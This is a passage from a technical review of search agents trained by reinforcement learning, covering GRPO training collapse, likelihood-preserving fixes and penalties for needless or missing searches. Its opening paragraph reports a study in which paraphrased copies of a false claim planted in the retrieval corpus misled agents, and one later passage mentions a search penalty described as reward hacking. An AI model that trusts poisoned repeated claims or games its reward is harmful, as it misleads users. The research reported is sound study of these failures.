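Another problem, reported in *EchoSpec* (2026), is that search agents trained by reinforcement learning follow false claims that are repeated. The study added several paraphrased copies of a false claim to the Wikipedia collection used by Search-R1, which still contained a passage with the correct answer. As a control, it added copies of the true claim instead. A simple program that used only the wording could not easily distinguish the true copies from the false ones. The agents may follow repeated claims because they were trained on Wikipedia, where a statement that appears in several articles is usually true.

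### Long answers, specialist documents and narrower tasks

Jin and colleagues also tried the method on questions that need long answers. They trained models on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose answers should cover several meanings, using F1 and a format reward. They then tested the models on ASQA and on ELI5, a set of requests for explanations not used in training. With GRPO, the 7B search model scored 0.504 on ASQA, compared with 0.437 for a model trained without a search engine. On ELI5, the search model scored 0.275 and the model without search scored 0.280. The results for the 3B and 14B models were similar.

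Searching therefore helped on the familiar kind of long question but not on the unfamiliar kind. F1 may have missed some improvement, since two good explanations can share few words. For full research reports, *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) uses a judge to score the text against a list of criteria. This allows training on a wider range of tasks, but the reward depends on the quality of the judge and the criteria.

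*PaperSearchQA* (2026) applied Search-R1's approach to specialist documents, training agents to search 16 million abstracts of biomedical papers. Because it trained the agents in that field, it does not test whether an agent trained on Wikipedia could search the same abstracts. None of the experiments discussed here uses private documents, such as a company's internal files, where the model would be much less likely to know the answer already.

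Allowing more searches in the test than in training did not help much either. None of Zhao and colleagues' four methods gained more than 0.3 points. They point out that nearly all of these multi-hop questions can be answered within eight searches, so harder questions might give a different result.

Cai and colleagues found that search training could even be a disadvantage when a model handled only part of the task. In their system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash divided each question into simple parts, a second model looked up each part, and a third wrote the final answer. As the second model, they tried a Qwen3-8B that Zhao and colleagues had trained with Search-R1's method. A language-model judge accepted 54.55% of the final answers with this model and 57.54% with the ordinary Qwen3-8B. By exact match, the trained model was slightly ahead, at 41.51% against 41.04%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the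 trained model had learned to plan and answer whole questions, so it planned again and searched too much when given only a simple part.

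## Why training collapses: shared first searches and falling confidence

GRPO needs less compute than PPO, the other main training algorithm, but it often becomes unstable when training search agents. In the Search-R1 experiments, GRPO learned faster at first because PPO's value model needs some training before its predictions are useful. After many steps, however, GRPO's reward collapsed while PPO's remained stable. Jin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and if a run collapsed, they tested the last checkpoint from before the collapse.

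The final scores are therefore a poor guide to stability. PPO scored much higher than GRPO with the 7B base model (0.431 against 0.350), but GRPO scored about 0.01 higher with the 7B instruct model and both 3B models. A run that will collapse can still produce a good model if someone stops it in time, but it can't benefit from longer training.

Jin and colleagues also varied the number of attempts per question under GRPO. The 7B base model scored 0.350 with five attempts, 0.363 with three and 0.410 with one. The model learned faster with larger groups of attempts, but training was more likely to collapse. With a single attempt there is no group average to subtract, so GRPO becomes REINFORCE and the advantage is the reward. A right answer then has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one 0, so training reinforces successes but never directly penalizes failures. This setting was the most stable, which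 suggests that the penalties in larger groups are involved in the collapse.

### Likelihood falls while the reward rises

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied what happens before the reward falls. They tracked the log-likelihood of correct trajectories, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote in them. These tokens have a positive advantage, so training should make them more probable. Deng and colleagues found that their probability often stalled or fell, and called this lazy likelihood displacement. For a correct trajectory, it occurs when

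$$\sum_{t}\Big[\ln \pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid \text{context}) - \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid \text{context})\Big] \le \epsilon$$

where each y is one action, meaning everything the model writes before the next search results arrive or the trajectory ends, and ε is a small or non-positive number. The retrieved text is part of the context, but its own probability does not count.

In a run on NQ, the likelihood of correct trajectories barely changed at first, although the reward was rising. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood declined slowly while the reward kept rising and the gradients stayed normal in size. After step 120, the likelihood fell sharply, the gradients grew rapidly and the reward began to drop. The gradients then exploded and the run collapsed.

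Correct trajectories can become less likely even as the model gets more questions right. Suppose the model starts with one way of answering a question correctly, which it uses 40% of the time, and later has five, each of which it uses 12% of the time. It is now right 60% of the time, though each correct trajectory is less likely than the original one was. A slow decline in likelihood is therefore not necessarily harmful, and the sharp fall after step 120 is better evidence that something is wrong.

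Deng and colleagues also measured how a single GRPO update changes the likelihood of right attempts in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They took the first 50 training questions, generated eight attempts at each, and kept the questions with both right and wrong attempts. For each question, they applied one update, measured the change, and reset the weights. Between steps 120 and 140 of training, the update made the right attempts less likely for more than half of the questions.

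Over the same period, the entropy of the model's output (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens) rose sharply. Response length and the proportion of valid searches hardly changed, so the falling likelihood was not simply due to longer trajectories or more searching.

### How training punishes a good search

A trajectory that ends in a wrong answer often begins with a good search. Deng and colleagues counted the first search in a wrong trajectory as correct if it returned the same documents as a search in a trajectory with a right answer. By this measure, about 60% of wrong trajectories began with a correct search by training step 140. GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, so it penalizes these searches along with the later mistakes.

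One of their examples is the question "Who won the NRL grand final in 2015?", about Australian rugby league. In one trajectory, the model searched for "NRL grand final 2015 winner" and answered "North Queensland Cowboys", which matches the reference answer. In the other, it searched for "who won nrl grand final 2015" and answered "North Queensland". The searches returned passages from the same article, and at least two of the three were the same. The first trajectory received a reward of 1 and the second 0, so training reinforced one query and penalized the other, although both had worked equally well. This is partly due to the strict exact-match reward, as F1 would have given the shorter answer 0.8.

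A good search gets a smaller total advantage when wrong attempts share it with right ones. In a group of five attempts with two right and three wrong, each right attempt has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. If only the two right attempts contain the good search, its advantages add up to +2.45. If two of the wrong attempts also contain it, the sum falls to a third of that, +0.82. If all five contain it, the sum is zero.

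By this count, sharing a search can remove the reason for its probability to rise, but cannot make it fall. For that, the wrong trajectories must have more weight than the right ones. Deng and colleagues' theory shows how this can happen. The effect of one token's update on another token is proportional to

$$\langle h, h' \rangle \;\times\; \langle e_{y} - \pi,\; e_{y'} - \pi' \rangle$$

Here h and h′ are the model's internal representations of the text before each token. The vector e has a 1 for the token the model wrote and 0 everywhere else, and π holds the probability the model gave each possible token, so their difference is the prediction error. A wrong trajectory therefore harms a right one most when their contexts are similar and the prediction errors are large.

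Suppose the model chooses between two tokens in nearly identical contexts and writes the same one in both trajectories. If that token had a probability of 0.9, each error is (0.1, −0.1) and their dot product is 0.02. If it had a probability of 0.5, each error is (0.5, −0.5) and the dot product is 0.5, 25 times as large. Right trajectories reinforce each other in the same way, but after about step 80 wrong trajectories had consistently lower likelihood, so their errors tended to be larger. Longer wrong trajectories also contribute more tokens, and Deng and colleagues' version of GRPO weights every token in the group equally.

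Search makes low likelihoods more common because retrieved passages are unlike the text the model writes. Masking the passages does not prevent this, because they remain in the model's context. Deng and colleagues found that, for both the 3B and 7B instruct models, the likelihood of the model's own text fell with each additional round of searching.

These effects can reinforce each other in what Deng and colleagues call a death spiral. Penalties from wrong trajectories make the model less confident, which makes the prediction errors larger and the next penalties stronger. In one late trajectory, the model had to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*. It produced a long stretch of near-nonsense, failed to write a valid search call, searched only after the program corrected it, and got the answer wrong. That trajectory added many improbable tokens to the update.

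### Penalizing the fall in likelihood

Deng and colleagues' remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes a good trajectory less likely. It protects every trajectory with an advantage of zero or more. If δ is the drop in a token's log-probability since the previous policy, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{actions}} \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k \delta_k > 0\Big]\sum_k \max(0, \delta_k)$$

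where N is the number of tokens in the protected trajectories. The penalty applies only if an action as a whole has become less likely, and then only to the tokens whose probability fell. If the drops for a three-token action are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, the total is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.4, before multiplying by λ/N. If they are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1, the action has become more likely overall and there is no penalty.

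Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps for all four Qwen2.5 models that Deng and colleagues trained, and the LLDS penalty prevented collapse in every one. With the 3B instruct model, plain GRPO collapsed at around step 200. Setting the penalty's strength, λ, to 0.01 delayed the collapse only to about step 220, while with λ at 0.2 the run was still stable at step 500.

The table compares average exact match with the Search-R1 results, including those with a format reward.

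| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with format reward | PPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.312 | 0.382 | 0.303 | 0.360; modified version 0.440 |
| 3B instruct | 0.336 | 0.319 | 0.325 | 0.441 |
| 7B base | 0.350 | 0.420 | 0.431 | 0.480 |
| 7B instruct | 0.396 | 0.378 | 0.385 | 0.483 |

Deng and colleagues report gains over plain GRPO of 37.1% for the 7B base model and 45.2% for the 3B base model. The 3B figure appears to use the wrong baseline. Their method's score of 0.440 is only 41% above plain GRPO's 0.312, but it is 45.2% above 0.303, the score for PPO and also for GRPO trained on NQ alone.

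Both percentages also depend on a weak baseline. The plain GRPO scores are taken from Search-R1's published results and come from checkpoints saved before a collapse. The improvements are still substantial against other baselines. The 7B base model with LLDS scores 11% higher than the same model with PPO, and the modified 3B version scores 15% higher than GRPO with a format reward.

The 3B base model needed the modification because LLDS stopped the collapse but the model still searched only once per question. Deng and colleagues therefore reduced the protection for the tokens of the final answer, to discourage the model from answering too early. This protection starts at zero and grows with the average number of searches, reaching full strength at two. The model then learned to search more than twice per question. The reward still depended only on the answer, but the number of searches now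 affected training by setting the strength of the protection.

### Repeating the runs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested LLDS alongside other methods on their own training data, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They used F1 as the reward and gave it only if the format was correct. They counted a run as collapsed if its reward, after nearly reaching its peak, stayed below 80% of that peak for five steps in a row.

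Plain GRPO collapsed at step 58 of 205 with Qwen2.5-7B, at step 40 of 205 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and at step 292 of 410 with Qwen2.5-3B. LLDS prevented the collapse for the first two models and raised the average F1 from 49.15 to 54.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.75 to 49.52 for Llama. With Qwen2.5-3B, LLDS produced no usable model, which Wu and colleagues think is because the penalty restricted exploration too much. Deng and colleagues had needed their modified version to get good results from the 3B base model, so the penalty may need adjusting for weaker models.

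These runs also suggest that penalties for failure are a major cause of collapse. Wu and colleagues found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. The advantages in a group sum to zero across trajectories, so this probably happened because the wrong trajectories contained more tokens. Increasing the weight of positive advantages made training more stable but led to a lower reward. Reducing it caused the model's language to deteriorate and training to collapse.

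Wu and colleagues' own method, CalibAdv, makes three changes to GRPO. The first is to put the opening think tag, which every trajectory must contain, in the prompt so that the model no longer has to write it. GRPO had clipped the two main pieces of this tag more than 5,400 times each, and the next most affected token only 102 times. With this change alone, the 7B model completed all 205 steps and its average F1 rose to 52.63. This supports the idea that text shared by right and wrong trajectories destabilizes training, although about 7% of the outputs were still close to nonsense.

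CalibAdv also reduces the penalty for a search in a wrong trajectory according to how many of the documents it retrieved appeared in successful attempts at the same question. If two of three did, the penalty falls to a third. This raised the F1 to 56.25. Wu and colleagues then gave positive and negative advantages equal total weight at the answer step, which eliminated the nonsense and raised the F1 slightly, to 56.70.

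### Other explanations

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also attributes collapse to improbable tokens that follow unfamiliar tool output, but emphasizes a gap in the clipping rule. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 between two updates, a ratio of 10. Clipping stops the token from contributing to the gradient if the advantage is positive, but the rule sets no upper limit on the ratio if the advantage is negative, so the token's contribution is multiplied by 10.

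Xue and colleagues therefore discard every trajectory that contains a turn with neither a complete tool call nor a final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems by writing code, and this filter raised its score on AIME 2024 from 20.8 to 50.5. Masking the improbable tokens gave a score of only 23.3. The filter was much less effective for search, where it delayed the collapse of the 7B model from step 58 to step 65 in Wu and colleagues' runs. This may be because a search trajectory can go wrong even when every turn contains a complete search or a final answer, as in the rugby example.

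Another explanation for collapse is a mismatch in the training software. Training systems usually generate trajectories with one program, built for speed, and compute the gradients with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs can give the same token different probabilities even with the same weights. The trainer then updates a slightly different policy from the one that generated the text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed this as the cause of collapse after four GRPO runs with tools failed on Qwen3-14B-Base. The usual fixes did not help, and even the runs that used each batch for only one update failed. Liu and colleagues have since revised their account and limited its claims to the runs that support them.

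The program that generates the text and the trainer can assign very different probabilities to the same token. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the first and about 0.01 in the second, while other tokens in the same text differed by only about 0.001. The mismatch may partly result from unstable training, because *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that it changes during training and that smaller updates can suppress it.

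*AT²PO* (2026) found a related problem while training Qwen3-4B with Search-R1's search settings. Its system converted the model's tokens to text and then back to tokens for training. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so the trainer could score tokens the model had never chosen. Keeping the original tokens removed the signs of collapse. When a search agent collapses, it probably makes sense to rule out this sort of error first, since it is much simpler to fix than the training algorithm.

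Deng and colleagues object that neither the software mismatch nor improbable tokens explain why PPO is more stable than GRPO. This is a good objection to the software explanation in particular, because Jin and colleagues used the same generation and training software for both algorithms. The mismatch might still trigger a collapse in a run that GRPO has already made fragile.

If GRPO training collapses because it penalizes good searches, PPO's stability is easier to explain. PPO's value model lets it apply most of the penalty for a wrong answer to what came after the search. But Deng and colleagues measured likelihoods under GRPO, so their results do not test this explanation directly.

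PPO can also fail. Search-R1's reward declined under PPO when each search returned five passages, and *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a PPO run with Qwen2.5-7B that broke down on multi-turn search. The paper attributes the breakdown to errors in the value model and highly variable probability ratios. In *Turn-PPO* (2025), which used a shopping task and a puzzle game, PPO matched GRPO or stabilized runs that had been unstable with GRPO. PPO therefore seems safer than GRPO, but it doesn't guarantee stable training.

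Two other studies of tool use suggest different causes. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can strengthen control tokens too much and disrupt the structure of tool calls, which fits the trouble Wu and colleagues had with the think tag. Alternating reinforcement learning with imitation training helped. *T²PO* (2026) attributes collapse to inefficient exploration and reduces collapse by suppressing actions that yield little information. Because such different repairs worked, a single cause seems unlikely, although falling likelihood could be a stage in several kinds of failure.

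LLDS is the best evidence that falling likelihood helps cause the collapse and is not only a symptom, since preventing the fall usually prevents the collapse. But LLDS could be working only because it keeps each update small. Against this, plain GRPO collapsed in Deng and colleagues' runs despite a weak KL penalty, and Wu and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not prevent collapse. General restraint on the model was not enough in these cases, though a stronger KL penalty might have been.

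### Is the sparse reward to blame?

Deng and colleagues conclude that rewards for the final answer are sufficient once GRPO is stable. With the 7B model, LLDS scored 0.483, compared with 0.439 for Tree-GRPO, the strongest method they tested that also rewards intermediate steps. Wu and colleagues found the same ranking under more equal conditions, with the same training data and search engine for every method. LLDS scored 54.70 and Tree-GRPO 52.47, and three other methods with step-level signals scored lower than both.

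This is good evidence that stable training helped more than those particular step rewards, but weaker evidence that the sparse reward is harmless. GRPO penalizes a good first search because it spreads one score over the whole trajectory, so Deng and colleagues' account implies that the instability comes partly from poor credit assignment.

Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that information about individual steps has some value once training is stable. When they halved the penalty for every search in a wrong trajectory, the 7B model scored 55.1. When they instead adjusted each penalty according to the documents the search found, it scored 56.7. The adjustment required no new labels, because the successful attempts showed which documents were useful.

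That source of information disappears when no attempt succeeds. LLDS can't replace it, because preserving the likelihood of failed attempts doesn't show the model how to improve them. For most of Wu and colleagues' training, 25–30% of the groups had no attempt with an F1 of at least 0.7, even though the questions were about Wikipedia and each attempt was limited to four searches.

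## Searching too much and too little

A training run that does not collapse usually produces a model that searches on most questions. The model may have learned to recognise which questions it cannot answer without searching, or only that searching usually helps. Test scores do not distinguish these two cases, because a needless search rarely spoils an answer and a lucky guess scores as well as a well-founded answer. Researchers therefore examine individual decisions about whether to search. Over-search means searching when the model could have answered without it, and under-search means failing to search when it needed to.

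### Counting needless and missing searches

*Search Wisely* (Peilin Wu, Mian Zhang and colleagues, May 2025) measured needless and missing searches in Search-R1 and R1-Searcher. The researchers split each trajectory into steps, one per sub-question. If a step contained a search, they removed the results and told the model to answer the sub-question from memory. If it could, they counted the search as needless. If a step contained no search, they checked what the model had written and counted an error as a missing search.

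By this count, Search-R1 could have skipped 27.7% of its searches and R1-Searcher 20.2%. Search-R1 made errors in 33.98% of the steps where it did not search, and R1-Searcher in 63%. Both models apparently search unnecessarily and also rely on memory when they should search.

The measure is imprecise in both directions. Suppose a model answers a sub-question correctly 40% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after a search. The search is worth making, but a single attempt from memory will succeed 40% of the time, and the test will then count the search as needless. A model that made only searches like this one would have an over-search rate of 40%.

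An error in a non-search step may also have nothing to do with searching. If the model finds that one director was born in 1932 and another in 1941, then concludes that the second is older, another search would not fix the mistake. A search would not help either if the document collection lacks the fact. But a lucky guess counts as a sound step, so the under-search rate can also be too low.

Measurements taken during training also show how unnecessary searching develops. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained a search agent with a reward for the answer only. By step 50, almost no trajectory answered without searching. The share of searches made after the model already had enough evidence kept rising and approached 50%. The model kept searching even though, in the same set of experiments, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to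 24.3% at step 300.

Tang and colleagues also tested fully trained 7B models. Search-R1 searched on 82.8% of the questions it could have answered from memory. A model trained by rejection sampling, which imitates correct attempts, did so on 52.5%. Reinforcement learning with an answer reward therefore seems to increase over-search, as one would expect, since the reward does not penalize needless searches.

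### Putting a price on each search

The obvious remedy is to subtract a price c from the reward for each search. If p is again the probability of searching, and the two q's are the chances of a right answer with and without a search, the expected reward for one question becomes

$$J = p\,(q_{\text{search}} - c) + (1-p)\,q_{\text{direct}}, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dp} = q_{\text{search}} - q_{\text{direct}} - c$$

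With a penalty of c per search, training favours a search only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than c. If c is 0.05, a hundred searches must produce more than five extra correct answers. For a multi-hop question, the gain in accuracy has to be compared with the total penalty for the whole series of searches, since the first may find only a name needed for the second.

The table compares two prices on three made-up questions.

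| Question | Right from memory | Right after searching | Searches needed | Best choice at c = 0.05 | Best choice at c = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fact | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1 | answer directly | answer directly |
| Obscure fact | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1 | search | search |
| Multi-hop | 0.10 | 0.45 | 2 | search | guess |

With the higher search penalty, searching twice on the multi-hop question yields an average reward of 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, while guessing yields 0.10. Training therefore favors guessing, and the model's accuracy on such questions falls from 45% to 10%.

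A search penalty that suits a trained model can also be too high at the start of training. At that stage, searching adds little to the chance of a right answer, so even a penalty of 0.05 per search can outweigh the benefit, and the model may stop searching before it has learned to search well. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) gives the same warning about strong tool penalties early in training.

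GRPO can magnify even a tiny penalty for searching, as it does a small format reward. Suppose that searching always leads to a right answer, while guessing is right 60% of the time. In a group of five attempts, four search once and the fifth guesses. If each search carries a penalty of 0.01, a right guess gets a reward of 1 and the other attempts get 0.99. The standard deviation of these rewards is 0.004, so the guess has an advantage of +2.0, compared with −2.0 when it is wrong. Over many such groups, the guess has an average advantage of +0.4, so training moves the model from 100% accuracy towards 60% to avoid a penalty of 0.01 per search.

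If all five attempts fail, they differ only in the search penalty, so the update favours those without searches. This often happens on the questions where the model most needs to learn to search. Several later methods therefore penalise searches only when the answer is right. The update then no longer favours guessing when every attempt fails, but a lucky guess still gets the same +2.0.

When Tang and colleagues added a fixed penalty on search calls, the number of searches fell sharply, accuracy stayed below that of the model trained without a penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. They call this reward hacking, but the model may simply have responded to the penalty as it was specified.

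Other penalties compare attempts with each other. *R1-Searcher++* adds a group reward that encourages the model to rely less on the search engine. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, proposed OTC, which rewards correct answers that need few tool calls. They report up to 68.3% fewer tool calls and up to 215.4% higher tool productivity, with comparable accuracy. Productivity is roughly the number of right answers per call, so it can rise even when accuracy falls. A model that gets 60 questions right with 200 calls has a productivity of 0.30. If it gets only 50 right with 50 calls, its productivity rises to 1.00.

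*AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC lost accuracy on mathematics problems, including a 14.2% drop in exact match. This is weak evidence about search, and the two methods had different limits on tool calls. *CARE-PO* (2026) points to a more general problem. OTC's standard is the fewest calls in any correct attempt in the group, which drifts as the model changes. The standard also depends on luck, because if the model guesses right without searching in one attempt, it falls to zero and every attempt that used search looks wasteful, however careful it was.

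### Charging only for what the model already knows

A better price would apply only when the model does not need to search. IKEA, the agent proposed in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent* (2025), adds a bonus to the answer reward for this purpose. Its aim is to avoid needless searches, delays and conflicts between what the model knows and what it retrieves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives the bonus as

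$$r = \begin{cases} r_{+}\left(1 - \dfrac{RT}{RT_{\max}}\right) & \text{right answer} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, no search} \\ r_{-} & \text{wrong answer after searching} \end{cases}$$

where RT is the number of searches and the second constant is the smaller one. If the larger constant is 0.6 and the limit is three searches, a right answer earns a bonus of 0.6 without a search, 0.4 after one, 0.2 after two and nothing after three. When every attempt fails, the bonus favours those that searched, whereas a plain price would favour those that did not.

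IKEA infers what the model knows from the attempts it happens to make. If the model always searches, none of those attempts shows whether it could have answered from memory. Tang and colleagues' method, SAAS, therefore makes a second group of attempts at each training question with the search engine switched off. It then sorts the questions into three kinds:

- If at least two attempts without search are right, the model does not need to search, and every search costs α.
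- If none of them is right but some attempt with search is, the model needs to search. Only searches beyond the smallest number in any correct attempt cost α.
- In all other cases searches are free.

The search penalty applies only to fully correct answers. Training begins with the answer reward alone, and the penalty is added once the validation score stops improving. The method sorts questions using the current model, so a question can move from one kind to another as the model learns.

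Requiring two right answers guards against lucky guesses. If the model guesses right 20% of the time and makes five attempts, at least one is right in 67% of cases, but at least two are right in only 26%. The 3B model's accuracy was 45.8% with a threshold of two, compared with 43.1% for one, 43.7% for three and 43.0% for four.

The first stage mattered more. When Tang and colleagues penalized searches from the beginning, the 3B model made 0.95 searches per question instead of 1.13, and its accuracy fell to 40.9%. When they used the untrained model to sort the questions just once, accuracy was 42.8%.

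With the 3B model, SAAS was more accurate than Search-R1 (45.8% against 41.2%, as judged by GPT-4) and searched less (1.13 times per question against 1.47). With the 7B model, SAAS scored 48.7% with 0.97 searches per question, and Search-R1 scored 42.9% with 1.25. The 7B SAAS model still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered from memory, so it had only partly learned to tell when a search was unnecessary. *LightSearcher* (2025) uses a similar rule, which applies a penalty only on questions the model can answer from memory and increases it with the number of calls beyond a recorded minimum.

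### Paying only for confident searches

*Search Wisely* proposed a different remedy, β-GRPO, which uses the model's confidence instead of a count. The confidence of a search call is the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in the query. A correct answer is rewarded only if this confidence is above a threshold. For example, a query whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 has a confidence of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.4, the attempt receives no reward even if the answer is correct.

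With a 3B model, β-GRPO raised average exact match on the seven question sets from 0.309 to 0.344. Under-search fell from 42.04% to 34.71%, but over-search fell only from 21.10% to 19.89%. The small effect on over-search is not surprising, since a model can be very sure how to word a query even when it already knows the answer. The gain in accuracy may come from the reward discouraging improbable tokens, which play a part in the collapse of GRPO, rather than from better search decisions.

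The method failed when training started from scratch. A model that has not learned to search probably writes few confident queries, so the threshold removes many of the rewards it would have learned from.

### Checking every step

The same group then tried to judge each decision during training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, had the model divide its reasoning into tagged steps, each with a conclusion and some with a search. The program checks every step:

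1. For a step with a search, it gives the query to the model as a plain question, without any results. GPT-4.1 mini then judges whether the model's answer means the same as the step's conclusion. If it does, the search was needless.
2. For a step without a search, GPT-5 mini judges whether the facts are right and the conclusion follows. If not, the step counts as under-search.

The reward combines these checks with the answer and the format:

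$$R = A\,(1-\lambda_f) + \lambda_f F + \lambda_p\, A F\, \frac{N_{\text{corr}}}{N}$$

A is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise. N is the number of steps, and N_corr is the number that passed. The main experiments set the format weight to 0.2 and the bonus weight to 0.4. A right answer in the right format with three of four steps passing earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2 regardless of its steps, so the model cannot gain by searching less and answering wrongly. It could in principle gain by adding trivial correct steps, which raise the share that pass.

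In *HiPRAG*, adding a bonus for steps to the GRPO training of a 7B model lowered over-search from 5.2% to 2.3% and under-search from 43.3% to 32.6%, and raised cover exact match from 61.2% to 67.2%. The abstract reports a larger drop in over-search, from over 27% to 2.3%, but the first figure comes from *Search Wisely*, which used a different test.

Wu and colleagues also trained the 3B instruct model with each check alone, using PPO.

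| Steps that count towards the bonus | Cover exact match | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Search steps only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
| Non-search steps only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Discouraging needless searches did not improve accuracy on its own, and it made under-search worse. Most of the gain came from checking the non-search steps. That check also catches faulty reasoning, so the model may have learned both to reason more carefully and to search at better moments. The gain does not depend much on a strong judge's knowledge, since the full method still scored 63.4% with judges of only 4 billion parameters.

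The over-search rates are hard to believe. On TriviaQA, HiPRAG's 7B model had a rate of 5.4%, but Tang and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers 55.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly without searching. They also found that HiPRAG searched on 100% of the questions it could have answered from memory. Part of the gap arises because one rate counts searches and the other counts questions. But TriviaQA questions mostly need a single fact, so the two rates should not be this far apart. The comparison of answers probably misses many needless searches, perhaps because the model's answer to the plain query differs in some detail from the conclusion.

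Wu and colleagues checked 200 trajectories by hand and found that the over-search labels were 98.3% accurate. But so few searches count as needless that a judge that never flagged one would be right more than 90% of the time.

The under-search rates have a different weakness. They are shares of the non-search steps, and when there are very few of those, small changes in the rates mean little. One 3B model trained without the bonus had rates of 33.3% on NQ, 66.7% on TriviaQA and MuSiQue, and 0.0% on Bamboogle, which look like one, two and none out of three non-search steps.

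### Comparing the model's belief with its action

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, use the model's own confidence instead of an outside judge to identify over-search and under-search. Before each decision in training, they ask the model separately whether it can answer the question confidently, given what it has read so far. The belief score is the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No", after scaling the two to add up to 1. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3, the score is 0.4, so the model should answer, and searching counts as over-search. If the score is negative, answering counts as under-search.

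The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} \times \left(1 + 0.1 \times \text{share of steps in which action and belief agree}\right)$$

so a wrong answer earns nothing, however consistent the model was. MetaRAG also changes how the model decides. The prompt proposes either searching or answering, chosen at random, and the model has to consider whether the proposal is right before it acts.

With the 3B model, MetaRAG reached an average exact match of 41.7% with 1.60 searches per question. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that gives separate credit to individual steps, reached 39.8% with 1.32. Without the reward for consistency, MetaRAG scored 41.9% but made 2.14 searches. That reward therefore cut searches by a quarter and barely changed accuracy, so it doesn't explain MetaRAG's lead over GiGPO. Part of the lead seems to come from considering a proposal first, since accuracy fell to 40.4% without that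 step.

Other variants repeat the pattern seen in HiPRAG. Rewarding only the avoidance of over-search gave 41.3% accuracy with an average of 1.33 searches, while rewarding only the avoidance of under-search gave 42.4% with 2.56. When Qi and colleagues also rewarded consistency in wrong trajectories, the average fell to 1.12 searches and accuracy to 39.6%. A model can be consistent by answering immediately with high confidence, so the consistency reward has to depend on whether the answer is correct.

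This method works only as well as the model's uncertainty separates questions it can answer from those it cannot. Qi and colleagues tested this separation in the 7B model using school mathematics, science questions and TriviaQA. They report the AUROC, the chance that the measure ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one. Guessing would score 50%. The untrained model scored 59.5%. Search-R1, HiPRAG and GiGPO all scored lower, and MetaRAG scored 60.2%. Ordinary search training thus seems to weaken the model's already limited ability to separate the two kinds of question. MetaRAG preserves that ability, but its score is still close to guessing.

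### Estimating reliability with and without the evidence

A model can get a single answer right by luck, so Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, estimate how often it would be right. Before training, they collected 50,000 points at which a model had searched, removed the search results, and had the model write 32 conclusions at each point. Conclusions made of less probable tokens were wrong more often. They used this relationship to fit a curve that converts the average uncertainty of a set of conclusions into an expected accuracy, or reliability.

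During training, the model writes several new conclusions for each step, and the curve gives their reliability. A step without a search scores its reliability minus a fixed reference value. A step with a search scores its reliability with the retrieved passages minus its reliability without them. If the passages raise reliability from 0.3 to 0.7, the search scores +0.4. If they raise it only from 0.90 to 0.92, the search scores +0.02. With a reference value of 0.5, the step in the second example would have scored +0.4 without a search, so a needless search scores lower than no search even though searching carries no penalty.

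The average of these scores has a weight of 0.2 in the reward and counts even when the final answer is wrong, so a good search in a failed attempt can earn some credit. However, a misleading passage can also make the model more certain. Sun and colleagues compared 10,000 pairs of conclusions and found that larger rises in reliability went with larger rises in judged accuracy, so the estimate is useful on average. Replacing the curve with the model's raw confidence lowered the 3B model's score from 65.9% to 61.9%.

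Sun and colleagues' 7B model averaged 69.3% by cover exact match, compared with 67.2% for HiPRAG. It made 20.9% fewer searches than HiPRAG on single-hop questions and 6.6% more on multi-hop ones, both of which are desirable changes. However, the HiPRAG accuracy matches the originally published scores, while the search counts come from Sun and colleagues' rebuilt version. The comparison may therefore combine the accuracy of one model with the searches of another. Each training step took 14.6% longer than with HiPRAG.

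### Whether searches go where knowledge is missing

Comparing search rates on TriviaQA and PopQA is a simple check on all these methods. Both datasets consist mainly of single-hop questions, but without searching, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answers 55.7% of TriviaQA questions and only 16.9% of PopQA questions. A model that searches only when it needs to should therefore search much less on TriviaQA. The table gives searches per question for 7B models.

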